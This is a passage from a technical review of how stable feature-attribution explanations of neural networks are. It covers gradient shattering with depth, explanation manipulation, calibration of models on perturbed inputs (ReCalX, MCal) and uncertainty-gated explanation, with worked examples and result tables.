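The function t rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Each half covers the full range from 0 to 1, so applying t to the result traces the whole tent shape twice. Every further application doubles the number of pieces and their steepness. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) shows that k applications of any function with this general shape give 2^(k−1) peaks, and so 2^k rising or falling pieces.

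| Applications of t | ReLUs | Pieces | Width of each piece | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | ±2 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 0.031 | ±32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.001 | ±1,024 |

The output stays between 0 and 1. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLUs to produce 1,024 pieces, because each of its ReLUs adds at most one border between pieces along a line.

After ten applications, the output is 0.1024 at both x = 0.4999 and x = 0.5001, but the gradient is −1,024 at the first point and 1,024 at the second. This is an extreme case, since a step of 0.001 can take the output all the way from 0 to 1. Unstable explanations are only to be expected for a function like that. Scaling the zigzag down gives a more worrying example:

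g(x) = x + t¹⁰(x)/1,024

Here t¹⁰ stands for ten applications of t. g never differs from x by more than 0.001, so its plot would look like a straight line, but its slope alternates between 0 and 2. At 0.4999 the gradient is 0, which would imply that the feature has no effect. At 0.5001 it is 2, which is twice the effect measured over a longer distance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give 0.5000 and 0.5002, because with a single feature completeness requires them to equal g(x) − g(0).

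### How many pieces ordinary networks have

According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number of pieces is typically polynomial in a network's width and exponential in its number of layers. Ordinary networks have far fewer. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of pieces along a line through a network with random weights is proportional to its number of ReLUs, regardless of depth. They also trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, to accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent, and the count stayed close to the number of ReLUs. By that rule, 20 ReLUs would give about 20 pieces instead of 1,024. The tent map's structure is also fragile. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a sawtooth network removed most of its pieces.

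In a companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same researchers bounded the average number of pieces per unit of volume by

(T · number of units)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of input features and T is a constant. The formula has no separate term for depth. The count stayed near its initial value during training, even when the networks had to memorise random data and more pieces would have helped.

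Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, trace the extreme oscillation to the size of the weights. In the repeated tent map, units after the first layer have incoming weights of 2 and −4, whose absolute values add up to 6, and this magnification compounds over the layers. Without it, repeated folding does not produce a dense zigzag. For functions of one variable, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that if this sum is at most 1, extra layers enlarge the range of possible functions by no more than a fixed factor, however many layers there are.

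This does not rule out instability in ordinary networks, whose weights are much larger than the theorem allows. In a layer of 200 ReLUs with the usual random starting weights, the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights add up to about 16.

Even with a modest number of pieces, every input is very close to a border. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from an input to the nearest border and found that it was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. If the same relation held for a network with a million ReLUs, a change of about a millionth would usually be enough to cross a border. But crossing a border switches a single unit on or off, which may barely affect the gradient of a wide network. Determining whether an explanation is stable therefore requires measuring how much the gradient changes over a given distance.

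### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes with the input in networks with random weights. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and they computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, because moving the input switches units on or off one at a time and each switch adds or removes one small term. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

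They explain the difference by counting paths. A path passes through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights of its connections. A path is active when all its units are on, and the gradient is the sum of the weights of all active paths. Different paths are uncorrelated when the network's weights are random, so the covariance between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are active for both.

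Suppose that each layer has N units and that the weights have variance 2/N, the usual choice for ReLU networks. If half the units are on for each input, every layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N/2 × 2/N = 1. If the units switch for the two inputs like independent coin flips, a quarter of them are on for both, and every layer multiplies the covariance by N/4 × 2/N = 1/2. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

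1/2^L

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, which gives every path a way around the layer. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 1 = 2 per layer and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation is

(3/4)^L

This is still an exponential decay. It becomes much slower with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to zero mean and unit variance over a batch of examples. As signals grow along the shortcut, normalisation makes each new layer's contribution relatively smaller. If a factor β also scales down what each layer adds, the correlation is approximately

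1/(β√L)

For small β, 1/√(β²(L − 1) + 1) is a closer approximation, and the last column of this table uses it:

| Layers | Plain | Residual | Residual with batch normalisation, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.71 |

With β = 1, the correlation at 100 layers drops to about 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same pattern in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As depth increased, gradients came to resemble noise much faster in the networks without shortcuts.

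The coin-flip assumption describes two typical inputs, such as photographs of different objects, and it is no cause for concern if their explanations differ. Two nearly identical inputs share most of their active units, so the assumption does not fit them. If a small change in the input turns off a share q of the active units in each layer and turns on equally many others, the path count gives a correlation of (1 − q)^L. With q = 1 per cent, the correlation is 0.61 after 50 layers and 0.37 after 100. It still falls exponentially with depth, but much more slowly than 1/2^L.

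Batch normalisation also appears to worsen shattering in plain networks, while it limits shattering in residual ones. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the coin-flip assumption holds on average with batch normalisation. In a plain network without batch normalisation, the share of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth, and by layer 50 units are either always on or always off. A unit that is always on is a linear function and adds no border, so such a network should shatter less than the formula predicts.

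### After training

All of this concerns networks at initialisation, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues state this clearly and expect shattering to decrease during training, but later work often omits this qualification. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe shattering as "a known property of deep networks" that grows with depth.

Trained networks are probably different, because badly shattered networks are hard to train. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, plain ReLU networks became less accurate as layers were added, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear model, which reached 40 per cent. Most of the deep networks that people want to explain were designed in ways that avoid this problem.

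Trained networks can still have erratic gradients. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a plain image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. This is one example from one network, and it does not show whether depth was the cause.

The noise in a trained model's gradients does not seem to be left over from the random starting weights. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared gradients before and after training on four image datasets and found them uncorrelated, with those after training at least ten times larger. Training therefore replaces the original gradients, but the new ones could be just as irregular.

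*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced the layers of a trained network with random ones, one after another. The explanations became worse at predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. Their maximum sensitivity, the largest change found in an explanation when the input moves slightly, remained almost the same. If that measure is right, the explanations' stability depended little on what the network had learned. Other studies report that training does matter. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reports that, in its experiments, the number of linear regions dropped rather suddenly late in training, as the networks became more robust to deliberately misleading inputs.

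Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, are not piecewise linear, because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The path formulas therefore do not apply to them directly. Their residual shortcuts and normalisation should still help stability. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods on several image transformers and a convolutional network, and found no uniform effect of architecture on stability. Grad-CAM++, which weights a late layer's features by gradients, had a maximum sensitivity of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16. On another transformer, Swin-B, it was as stable as the older Grad-CAM method. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the input, reached 73.5 on Swin-B.

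The paper hypothesizes that Swin-B's division of the image into windows may cause sudden jumps when noise affects parts near a window's edge. The most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.090, produced nearly flat maps that did not locate anything. No one appears to have measured how the correlation between gradients at neighbouring inputs depends on the depth of a trained transformer.

### When the output stays the same

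A changing gradient would be less troubling if the prediction changed with it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that it need not. They took an image x, chose an arbitrary target map hᵗ, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, f here gives the network's scores for all classes, and γ sets how strongly to penalise a change in them. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat, although the alteration was hardly visible. They repeated the search on 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. VGG-16's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was about 0.001.

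One account of this instability considers the surface formed by all inputs that produce the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it greatly changes the gradient's direction while the output stays constant.

A single ReLU can produce such a bend. The function min(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) switch too, because they attribute the whole output to the smaller feature. Shapley values with the same baseline are (0.5, 0.5) at both points.

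At the corner of this surface, the curvature is infinite. To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU by the softplus function, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as its sharpness κ increases:

softplus(s) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κs))

If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points p and p₀ on the same surface

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ κC · d(p, p₀)

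Here λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest route along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The theorem also requires the surface to be connected in the neighbourhood and the gradient there never to be close to zero.

For the minimum function with κ = 1,000, the gradient still changes from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1) between the two points. With κ = 1, it changes only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025). Smoother activations are therefore a possible remedy, but they change the function being differentiated.

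The bound gives the most an explanation could change, and the actual change may be much smaller. The bound becomes infinite for a true ReLU network, and depth can affect it only through C. The experiments used a few thousand steps of deliberate search, so they show that directions that destabilize explanations exist near ordinary images, but random noise may rarely point in one of them.

### A plateau at very small noise

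Chiaburu and colleagues added random noise to ten handwritten digits and measured the variance of a small convolutional network's explanations. Under the first-order propagation formula, this variance should shrink in proportion to the variance of the noise. It did for occlusion, but for the gradient-based methods it reached a plateau. Their explanations varied about as much with a noise level of 10⁻⁶ as with noise many thousands of times larger.

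A flat curve over several orders of magnitude suggests that the digits lay on a border, or extremely close to one. Dense borders alone would not easily produce such a plateau, because if a digit lay at some distance from its nearest border, small enough noise would not cross that border and the gradient would become constant. The network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) produces a plateau at (0.5, 0.5), which lies on its border. However small the noise, the gradient is (1, 1) about half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, so the variance of each component is always 0.25.

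Digit images may be especially prone to this because most of their pixels are exactly zero. Any unit that receives only blank background and has a bias of zero is exactly at its switching point. One could check this explanation by adding noise only to the pen strokes, or by computing each digit's distance to the nearest border.

When Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU from the network, the plateau disappeared. This is strong evidence that the plateau required the ReLU, although removing it also removes most of the network's nonlinearity. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would show whether its sharp fold was responsible. By contrast, the plain gradient of their other network, which predicted fuel consumption and also used ReLUs, did not vary at all under small noise, presumably because every car was well inside a single linear piece. ReLUs therefore do not guarantee a plateau.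 Neither experiment varied the number of layers, so the plateau is not evidence about depth.

### Is the noise in a saliency map real?

A gradient drawn as an image is called a saliency map, and it usually looks like a scatter of dots with a faint outline of the object. Researchers disagree about whether the dots accurately describe a network that depends on scattered pixels or are meaningless local variation, like the zigzag in g. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs of every layer and so receive a nonzero gradient.

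To test whether saliency maps are truthful, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels. The corner then contained no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the maps still highlighted it. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful. However, a network can respond to pixels that don't help it classify images, and a nonzero gradient in the corner would then describe the model correctly. To tell which is the case, one would have to change the corner and check whether the output changes as the gradient predicts.

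They also blanked out parts of the network's internal feature maps. Removing object features reduced the correct class's score more than removing background features did, yet the background features seemed to pass through the layers about as readily. In Inception V4, a much deeper network, small gradients in irrelevant regions grew as the calculation moved back towards the input. This supports their proposal and suggests that depth plays a part, although they judged only by eye how often each kind of feature passes through.

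The best evidence for meaningless variation comes from Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They removed the fine detail from gradients with a low-pass filter and used the filtered gradients to predict how the output would respond to a small change in the image. The filtered gradients predicted this response almost as well as the originals did, and better than shuffled gradients, random ones or zeros. Most of the fine detail therefore had little effect on the output for changes of that size. Results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for an image transformer were consistent with this.

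Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the noise in gradient explanations to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling spreads the gradient across the block and left much less of this pattern. An untrained ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers, had the same pattern, so it cannot have been learned. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) also links the noise to how convolutional networks shrink images.

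Training data can also leave the gradient undetermined, even in a model without depth or ReLUs. In the training data of models A and B, x₁ always equals x₂, so the function f(x) = (1 − c)x₁ + c·x₂ fits perfectly for any c. With c = 1,000, its gradient is (−999, 1,000). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a general theorem for data that lie on a smooth surface inside the space of all possible inputs. A function known only on that surface can be extended to the rest of the space with any chosen slopes perpendicular to the surface. Real images do not fill the space of all pixel values, so a large part of an image gradient may be undetermined by the training data. That part would accurately describe the model's response to unnatural changes but would be irrelevant to natural ones.

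Which of these readings is right depends on the size and direction of the change being considered, so they conflict less than they seem to. The gradient of g is exactly right for steps much shorter than 0.001 but useless for longer ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method. The filtering experiment gives the clearest way to decide in a particular case, which is to state which changes matter and then test whether the disputed detail helps predict their effect.

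### Depth, or something that comes with it?

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, come closest to isolating the effect of depth in trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, using 20 random initializations for each design. They then computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by the size of its standard deviation across the 20 networks. This ratio fell consistently with depth and rose with width. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling caused the largest drop.

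Larger networks gave less uniform results. These are the ratios for ResNet18 and ResNet101, which have 18 and 101 layers, on two sets of photographs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 101 layers | Imagenette, 18 layers | Imagenette, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
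| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.593 | 1.373 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

The plain gradient became noisier with depth on both datasets, while each of the other methods improved or stayed level on at least one. Woerl and colleagues also tested the 19-layer VGG19 on Imagenette with softplus functions in place of its ReLUs. The gradient ratio was 0.585, close to ResNet18's, so the sharp folds that ReLUs create cannot be the only source of this noise. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation barely changed the ratio, with values of 0.694 and 0.702.

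The ratio measures how much gradients differ between retrained networks on the same image. It provides little direct evidence of how gradients respond to small changes in the image. A gradient could be consistent across retrained networks but sensitive to such changes, or the reverse. The experiment also did not hold accuracy fixed.

The stability of explanations can change during training, so a model's accuracy matters. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) followed three image classifiers as they learned and found that Grad-CAM explanations became more sensitive to small input changes as accuracy rose. VGG16 was by far the most sensitive, followed by ResNet50 and then ConvNeXt. Depth alone does not explain this ranking, because ResNet50 has about three times as many layers as VGG16 but was more stable. The ranking was reversed for CRAFT, a method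 that combines heatmaps of learned concepts.

Comparing architectures at similar accuracy does not isolate the effect of depth on stability either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared networks that all scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure of classification quality. With one explainer, LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest stability score at 0.777, followed by DenseNet201 at 0.699 and ResNet50V2 at 0.519. With Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's score fell by 17.3 per cent, below DenseNet201's 0.690, and ResNet50V2's fell to 0.383. DenseNet201 has about four times as many layers as ResNet50V2 and was more stable with both explainers, but these networks also differ in their shortcuts, widths and block designs, so the difference in stability cannot be attributed to depth alone.

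No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary depth alone while holding accuracy fixed. Such an experiment could train plain and residual networks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers, all with the same pooling steps, and stop each one when it reaches the same test accuracy. One series should keep the width constant, and another should narrow the deeper networks so that the total number of ReLUs stays the same, because extra ReLUs add borders between linear regions even when depth doesn't change. Versions with and without normalisation, and with smooth activations in place of ReLUs, would separate the effects of normalisation and activation function from the effect of depth. A parallel series could use transformers with different numbers of blocks.

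For each network, the experimenters would measure the correlation between the gradients at an image and at slightly altered copies, over a range of distances, both before and after training. They would also record how much the output changed, to distinguish unstable explanations from real changes in the prediction. If the correlation in trained networks fell with depth in every series, by more than it varied between random initializations, depth itself would be responsible. If it fell only in networks without shortcut connections, or depended mainly on the pooling and the activation function, depth alone would not explain the instability.

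## Unreliable model outputs on altered and unfamiliar inputs

Gradients describe how a network behaves very close to the input. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values also need its outputs on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like the training data. Suppose models A and B disagree at (0, 1) and (1, 0) because the training data contain no such inputs. Occlusion needs A's outputs at both points to explain its prediction at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If a network's outputs on such inputs are erratic, the explanation will be too, even with no sampling error.

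Shapley values are particularly vulnerable to unreliable model outputs on altered inputs. They give equal weight to every possible number of features already present, so on average about half of the features are missing when the model runs.

### Blank patches and impossible combinations

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image transformer that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This is an example of missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain classes when parts of the input are removed. An attribution based on these outputs would credit the irrelevant parts with the diagnosis.

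Unreliable model outputs also affect the tests that researchers use to judge explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that an attribution can look faithful in a removal test merely because the model performs poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

One remedy, replacing missing features with realistic values instead of black patches, requires another model, which then has to be validated. It also changes what the attribution measures. In the earlier example f = y², averaging over realistic values gave credit to a feature that the model never used. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign of this credit can reverse from one valid dataset to another. It also proves that adding m − 1 redundant copies of a feature cuts the original's attribution to 1/m of its former value.

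Replacing values with realistic ones can still produce impossible inputs. *RelShap* (2026) studies data in which a person's life stage depends on their age. As invalid combinations increased, KernelSHAP gave less credit to age and more to life stage. Two methods that estimate realistic values prevented most invalid combinations but still had violation rates of about 5 per cent. *RelShap* excludes impossible combinations outright, which works when someone can write down the rules for valid combinations.

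People may not prefer explanations that use realistic inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of Shapley values as the clearest. That variant draws each missing feature independently of the others, which makes unrealistic inputs more common.

### How miscalibration distorts importance

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, keep the unrealistic inputs and try to correct the model's outputs on them. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions given a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Classifiers that are roughly calibrated on ordinary inputs can be badly miscalibrated on perturbed ones.

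Let f_S(x) be the model's output when only the features in S keep their values. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of S as the amount by which the average loss falls when the model sees S instead of nothing:

v(S) = E[loss(f_∅(X), Y)] − E[loss(f_S(X), Y)]

The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. They prove that

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S(X); Y) − CE(f_S)

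The first term is the baseline bias, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's prediction for a completely blanked input and the true class frequencies P_Y. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The middle term is the information the model's output carries about the true class. CE is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities and the actual class frequencies among cases given those probabilities.

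The average cross-entropy of f_S equals the entropy of the classes, minus the information, plus the calibration error. A blank input carries no information, so its loss is the entropy plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the formula. This assumes that all fully perturbed inputs look the same, which is true if the images are blacked out but not if they are blurred.

Suppose two classes are equally common and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 on a blank input, so the baseline bias is zero. When the model sees only x₁, it gives one class a probability of 0.99 but is right 80 per cent of the time.

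| Model that sees only x₁ | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, states 0.99 | 0.193 | 0.429 | −0.236 |
| Recalibrated, states 0.80 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |

The feature x₁ is informative, since 80 per cent is much better than guessing. But the original model is overconfident, and its few confident mistakes are penalised so heavily that x₁ appears to make predictions worse.

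### One temperature for each level of damage

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score z_k for each class k and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T before that step:

f(x)_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. In the example above, T = 3.3 turns 0.99 into 0.80.

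People normally fit T on unaltered inputs. ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each level of perturbation:

1. Divide the share of missing features, from 0 to 1, into equal bins. Ten are enough, because more bring little further improvement.
2. For each bin, take 200 labelled validation examples and create 10 random perturbations of each at that level.
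3. Choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy on those 2,000 perturbations.
4. When an explainer later queries the model, apply the temperature that matches the share of features it has removed.

On ImageNet photographs with black pixels as the baseline, the highest calibration errors across perturbation levels were:

| Network | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
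| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the error for ViT and in seven of eight comparisons on tabular data. A likely reason is that these models are underconfident on ordinary inputs, so the fitted temperature T is below 1 and makes their already overconfident outputs on perturbed inputs even more confident. ReCalX reduced the highest error in all eight tabular comparisons, usually by more than 75 per cent, but by only 7 per cent for one network on credit data.

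Calibration error depends on the baseline as well as the network. Blurring parts of the image instead of blacking them out cut ViT's original error from 0.262 to 0.037 but left ResNet50's at 0.416. For most networks the error grew as more of the image was removed, but ResNet50's was highest when only a little was missing.

### The guarantee for a single explanation

Predictive power is an average over a dataset, but people usually want to explain one prediction. For that case Decker and colleagues give a bound. If φ is the explanation of x, φ* is the one that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would receive, and n is the number of features, then with probability at least 1 − δ

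‖φ − φ*‖²/n ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ))

where CE_max is the largest calibration error over all feature subsets. At δ = 0.05 the square root is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the left-hand side can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore true of any two explanations, however badly calibrated the model is. The added term falls below 4 only if one accepts a confidence level of less than about 86 per cent, and it doesn't shrink with better calibration or more data.

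The guarantee is stronger for the average over inputs. Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two probabilities can be, given their KL divergence. Applied to each term of the Shapley formula, it shows that the expected squared error of every Shapley value is at most 2·CE_max, with no additional term. With the ResNet50 figures, this limit drops from 0.84 to 0.026, so the typical error is at most 0.91 before ReCalX and 0.16 after it. An error of 0.16 is still large when a method divides a probability among dozens of image regions. The reported calibration errors also pool many subsets at each level, and calibration is probably worse for some individual subsets. The theory gives good reason to expect ReCalX to help, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

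### Do the explanations improve?

Decker and colleagues measured the average and maximum sensitivity of explanations to tiny changes in 200 ImageNet photographs. They generated the explanations with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion. ReCalX reduced average sensitivity by 5 to 23 per cent with black pixels as the baseline and by 3 to 13 per cent with blurring, depending on the network and method. Maximum sensitivity sometimes fell more, as with KernelSHAP on DenseNet121 (from 2.65 to 1.54), but it barely changed for feature ablation on the same network (from 0.777 to 0.776).

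Some of the sensitivity of LIME and KernelSHAP is sampling error, as in the stability test by Slack and colleagues. Feature ablation is deterministic, and its average sensitivity also fell for every network, which suggests that miscalibration causes some real instability. But higher temperatures may instead have reduced sensitivity by flattening the outputs, which shrinks the attributions and any change in them. Sensitivity measures often divide by the size of the explanation to rule this out, and the result is convincing only if the measure used in this experiment did so.

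The other main test was remove-and-retrain. Decker and colleagues ranked the features of tabular datasets by their average Shapley values over 1,000 examples, trained a new network without the top ones and recorded how much the loss rose. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 per cent with the ReCalX ranking and by 24 per cent with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed on the four datasets in the main comparison, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss.

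Remove-and-retrain shows which features carry information about the true class that the remaining features lack. It has been described as finding the features that a model relies on, but the two can differ. Model A relies entirely on x₁, yet if someone deletes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the test would score x₁ as unimportant. ReCalX should do well on this test because it fits its temperatures to the true labels.

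Similar caution applies to the results in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers. For Shapley values on DenseNet, ReCalX raised the rank correlation between the explanation and the regions that people considered important from 0.164 to 0.240. For LIME, the correlation rose only from 0.193 to 0.210. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation. If a network classifies a dog based on the grass around it, a faithful explanation should highlight the grass, even if people consider only the dog important.

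### Is it still the same model?

ReCalX never changes the predicted class, and Decker and colleagues also require that recalibration preserve the information in the model's output. The information requirement alone would permit swapping the labels "tumor" and "healthy" in every output, since anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. ReCalX stays close to the original model because it preserves the ranking of classes.

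Even so, the ranking of features can change. With three features, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ differ by

½[v({1}) − v({2})] + ½[v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3})]

where v is now the probability of one class. Suppose the log-odds of that class are 2 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂, 0 with x₁ and x₃, and 1 with x₂ and x₃. The original model then puts x₁ ahead by 0.07. If calibration calls for T = 4 when two features are missing and T = 1 when one is, x₂ comes out ahead by 0.05. No predicted class has changed, but the explanation now names a different feature as the more important.

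The right ranking depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn which features help to identify a disease has little interest in how overconfident the network becomes on half-black scans. An engineer may care a great deal, because a damaged sensor could produce such a scan and the deployed network would respond with its original confidence. The probability for the complete input may also change because the lowest bin has its own temperature, in which case the attributions add up to a probability that the user never saw.

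MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, changes the model more than temperature scaling does. It replaces the raw scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are fitted so that the prediction on a blanked input matches the original prediction on the complete input. MCal can therefore change "healthy" back to "tumor", which temperature scaling cannot do. Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on blanked and on complete inputs. On one of their medical image datasets, the bias was 0.170 originally, 0.165 with temperature scaling and 0.009 with MCal. Temperature scaling could not do well on this measure, because the measure depends only on predicted classes.

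The measure can penalise a well-calibrated model. If 60 per cent of patients have a tumour, a perfectly calibrated model should predict "tumour" for every completely black scan. Its class frequencies would then be 100 and 0 per cent instead of 60 and 40, and the measure would report a bias of 0.51. A low score therefore means that class frequencies have stayed the same, but a good model's frequencies should sometimes change. Sridhar and colleagues intend people to deploy the corrected model, so the explanation at least describes the model in use. The corrected model was about as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs.

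### Refusing to explain uncertain predictions

The input itself can also be unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, proposes measuring a prediction's epistemic uncertainty before explaining it. Above a threshold, the system either switches to a more thorough explainer or defers, giving no explanation. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the uncertainty is the variance of the trees' predictions. For neural networks, it comes from 50 runs with dropout.

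Gating saves computation because measuring uncertainty takes far fewer model runs than explaining does. If the uncertainty takes m runs, an explanation takes d, and the gate defers a share ν of the inputs, the cost relative to explaining everything is

m/d + (1 − ν)

With 50 runs for dropout, 5,000 for LIME and half the inputs deferred, this is 0.51.

The best evidence that uncertainty predicts instability comes from a test by Mikriukov and colleagues. They sorted the test examples of three tabular datasets by a random forest's uncertainty, divided them into low, medium and high groups of equal size, and drew 50 examples from each group. They added random noise at three strengths, ten times each, and compared the SHAP rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. In every dataset and at every noise strength, the low group had the most stable rankings, followed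 by the medium group, while the high group's rankings were much less stable. Since every group received the same noise, the difference must come from the examples themselves.

They then tested deferral on 500 examples from each dataset at ten noise levels, counting an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. After deferring the most uncertain half, 99.6 per cent of the remaining explanations were stable on Bean, 100 per cent on Rice and 73.5 per cent on Wine. The published precision and recall also determine how many explanations were stable to begin with, and how many stable ones the gate refused:

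| Dataset | Stable without a gate | Stable among those kept | Stable among those deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

Gating removed almost all the unstable explanations on Bean and Rice, but most of the explanations it withheld were stable. On Wine, it did only moderately better than deferring at random. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the subjective quality scores, which leaves the uncertainty at a similar level for most wines. The mixture of noise levels may make gating look more effective than it is. They computed uncertainty on the noisy inputs, and stronger noise both raises uncertainty and destabilises explanations, so the gate may partly be detecting how much noise they had added.

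Results were weaker for a neural network explained with LIME. Deferring half the inputs raised the average τ from 0.635 to 0.692 on Bean and from 0.751 to 0.811 on Rice. On Wine, the average fell from 0.747 to 0.725, and to 0.722 when 70 per cent were deferred. The paper fairly calls this "near-constant", but a gate that defers half the inputs should raise the average for the rest.

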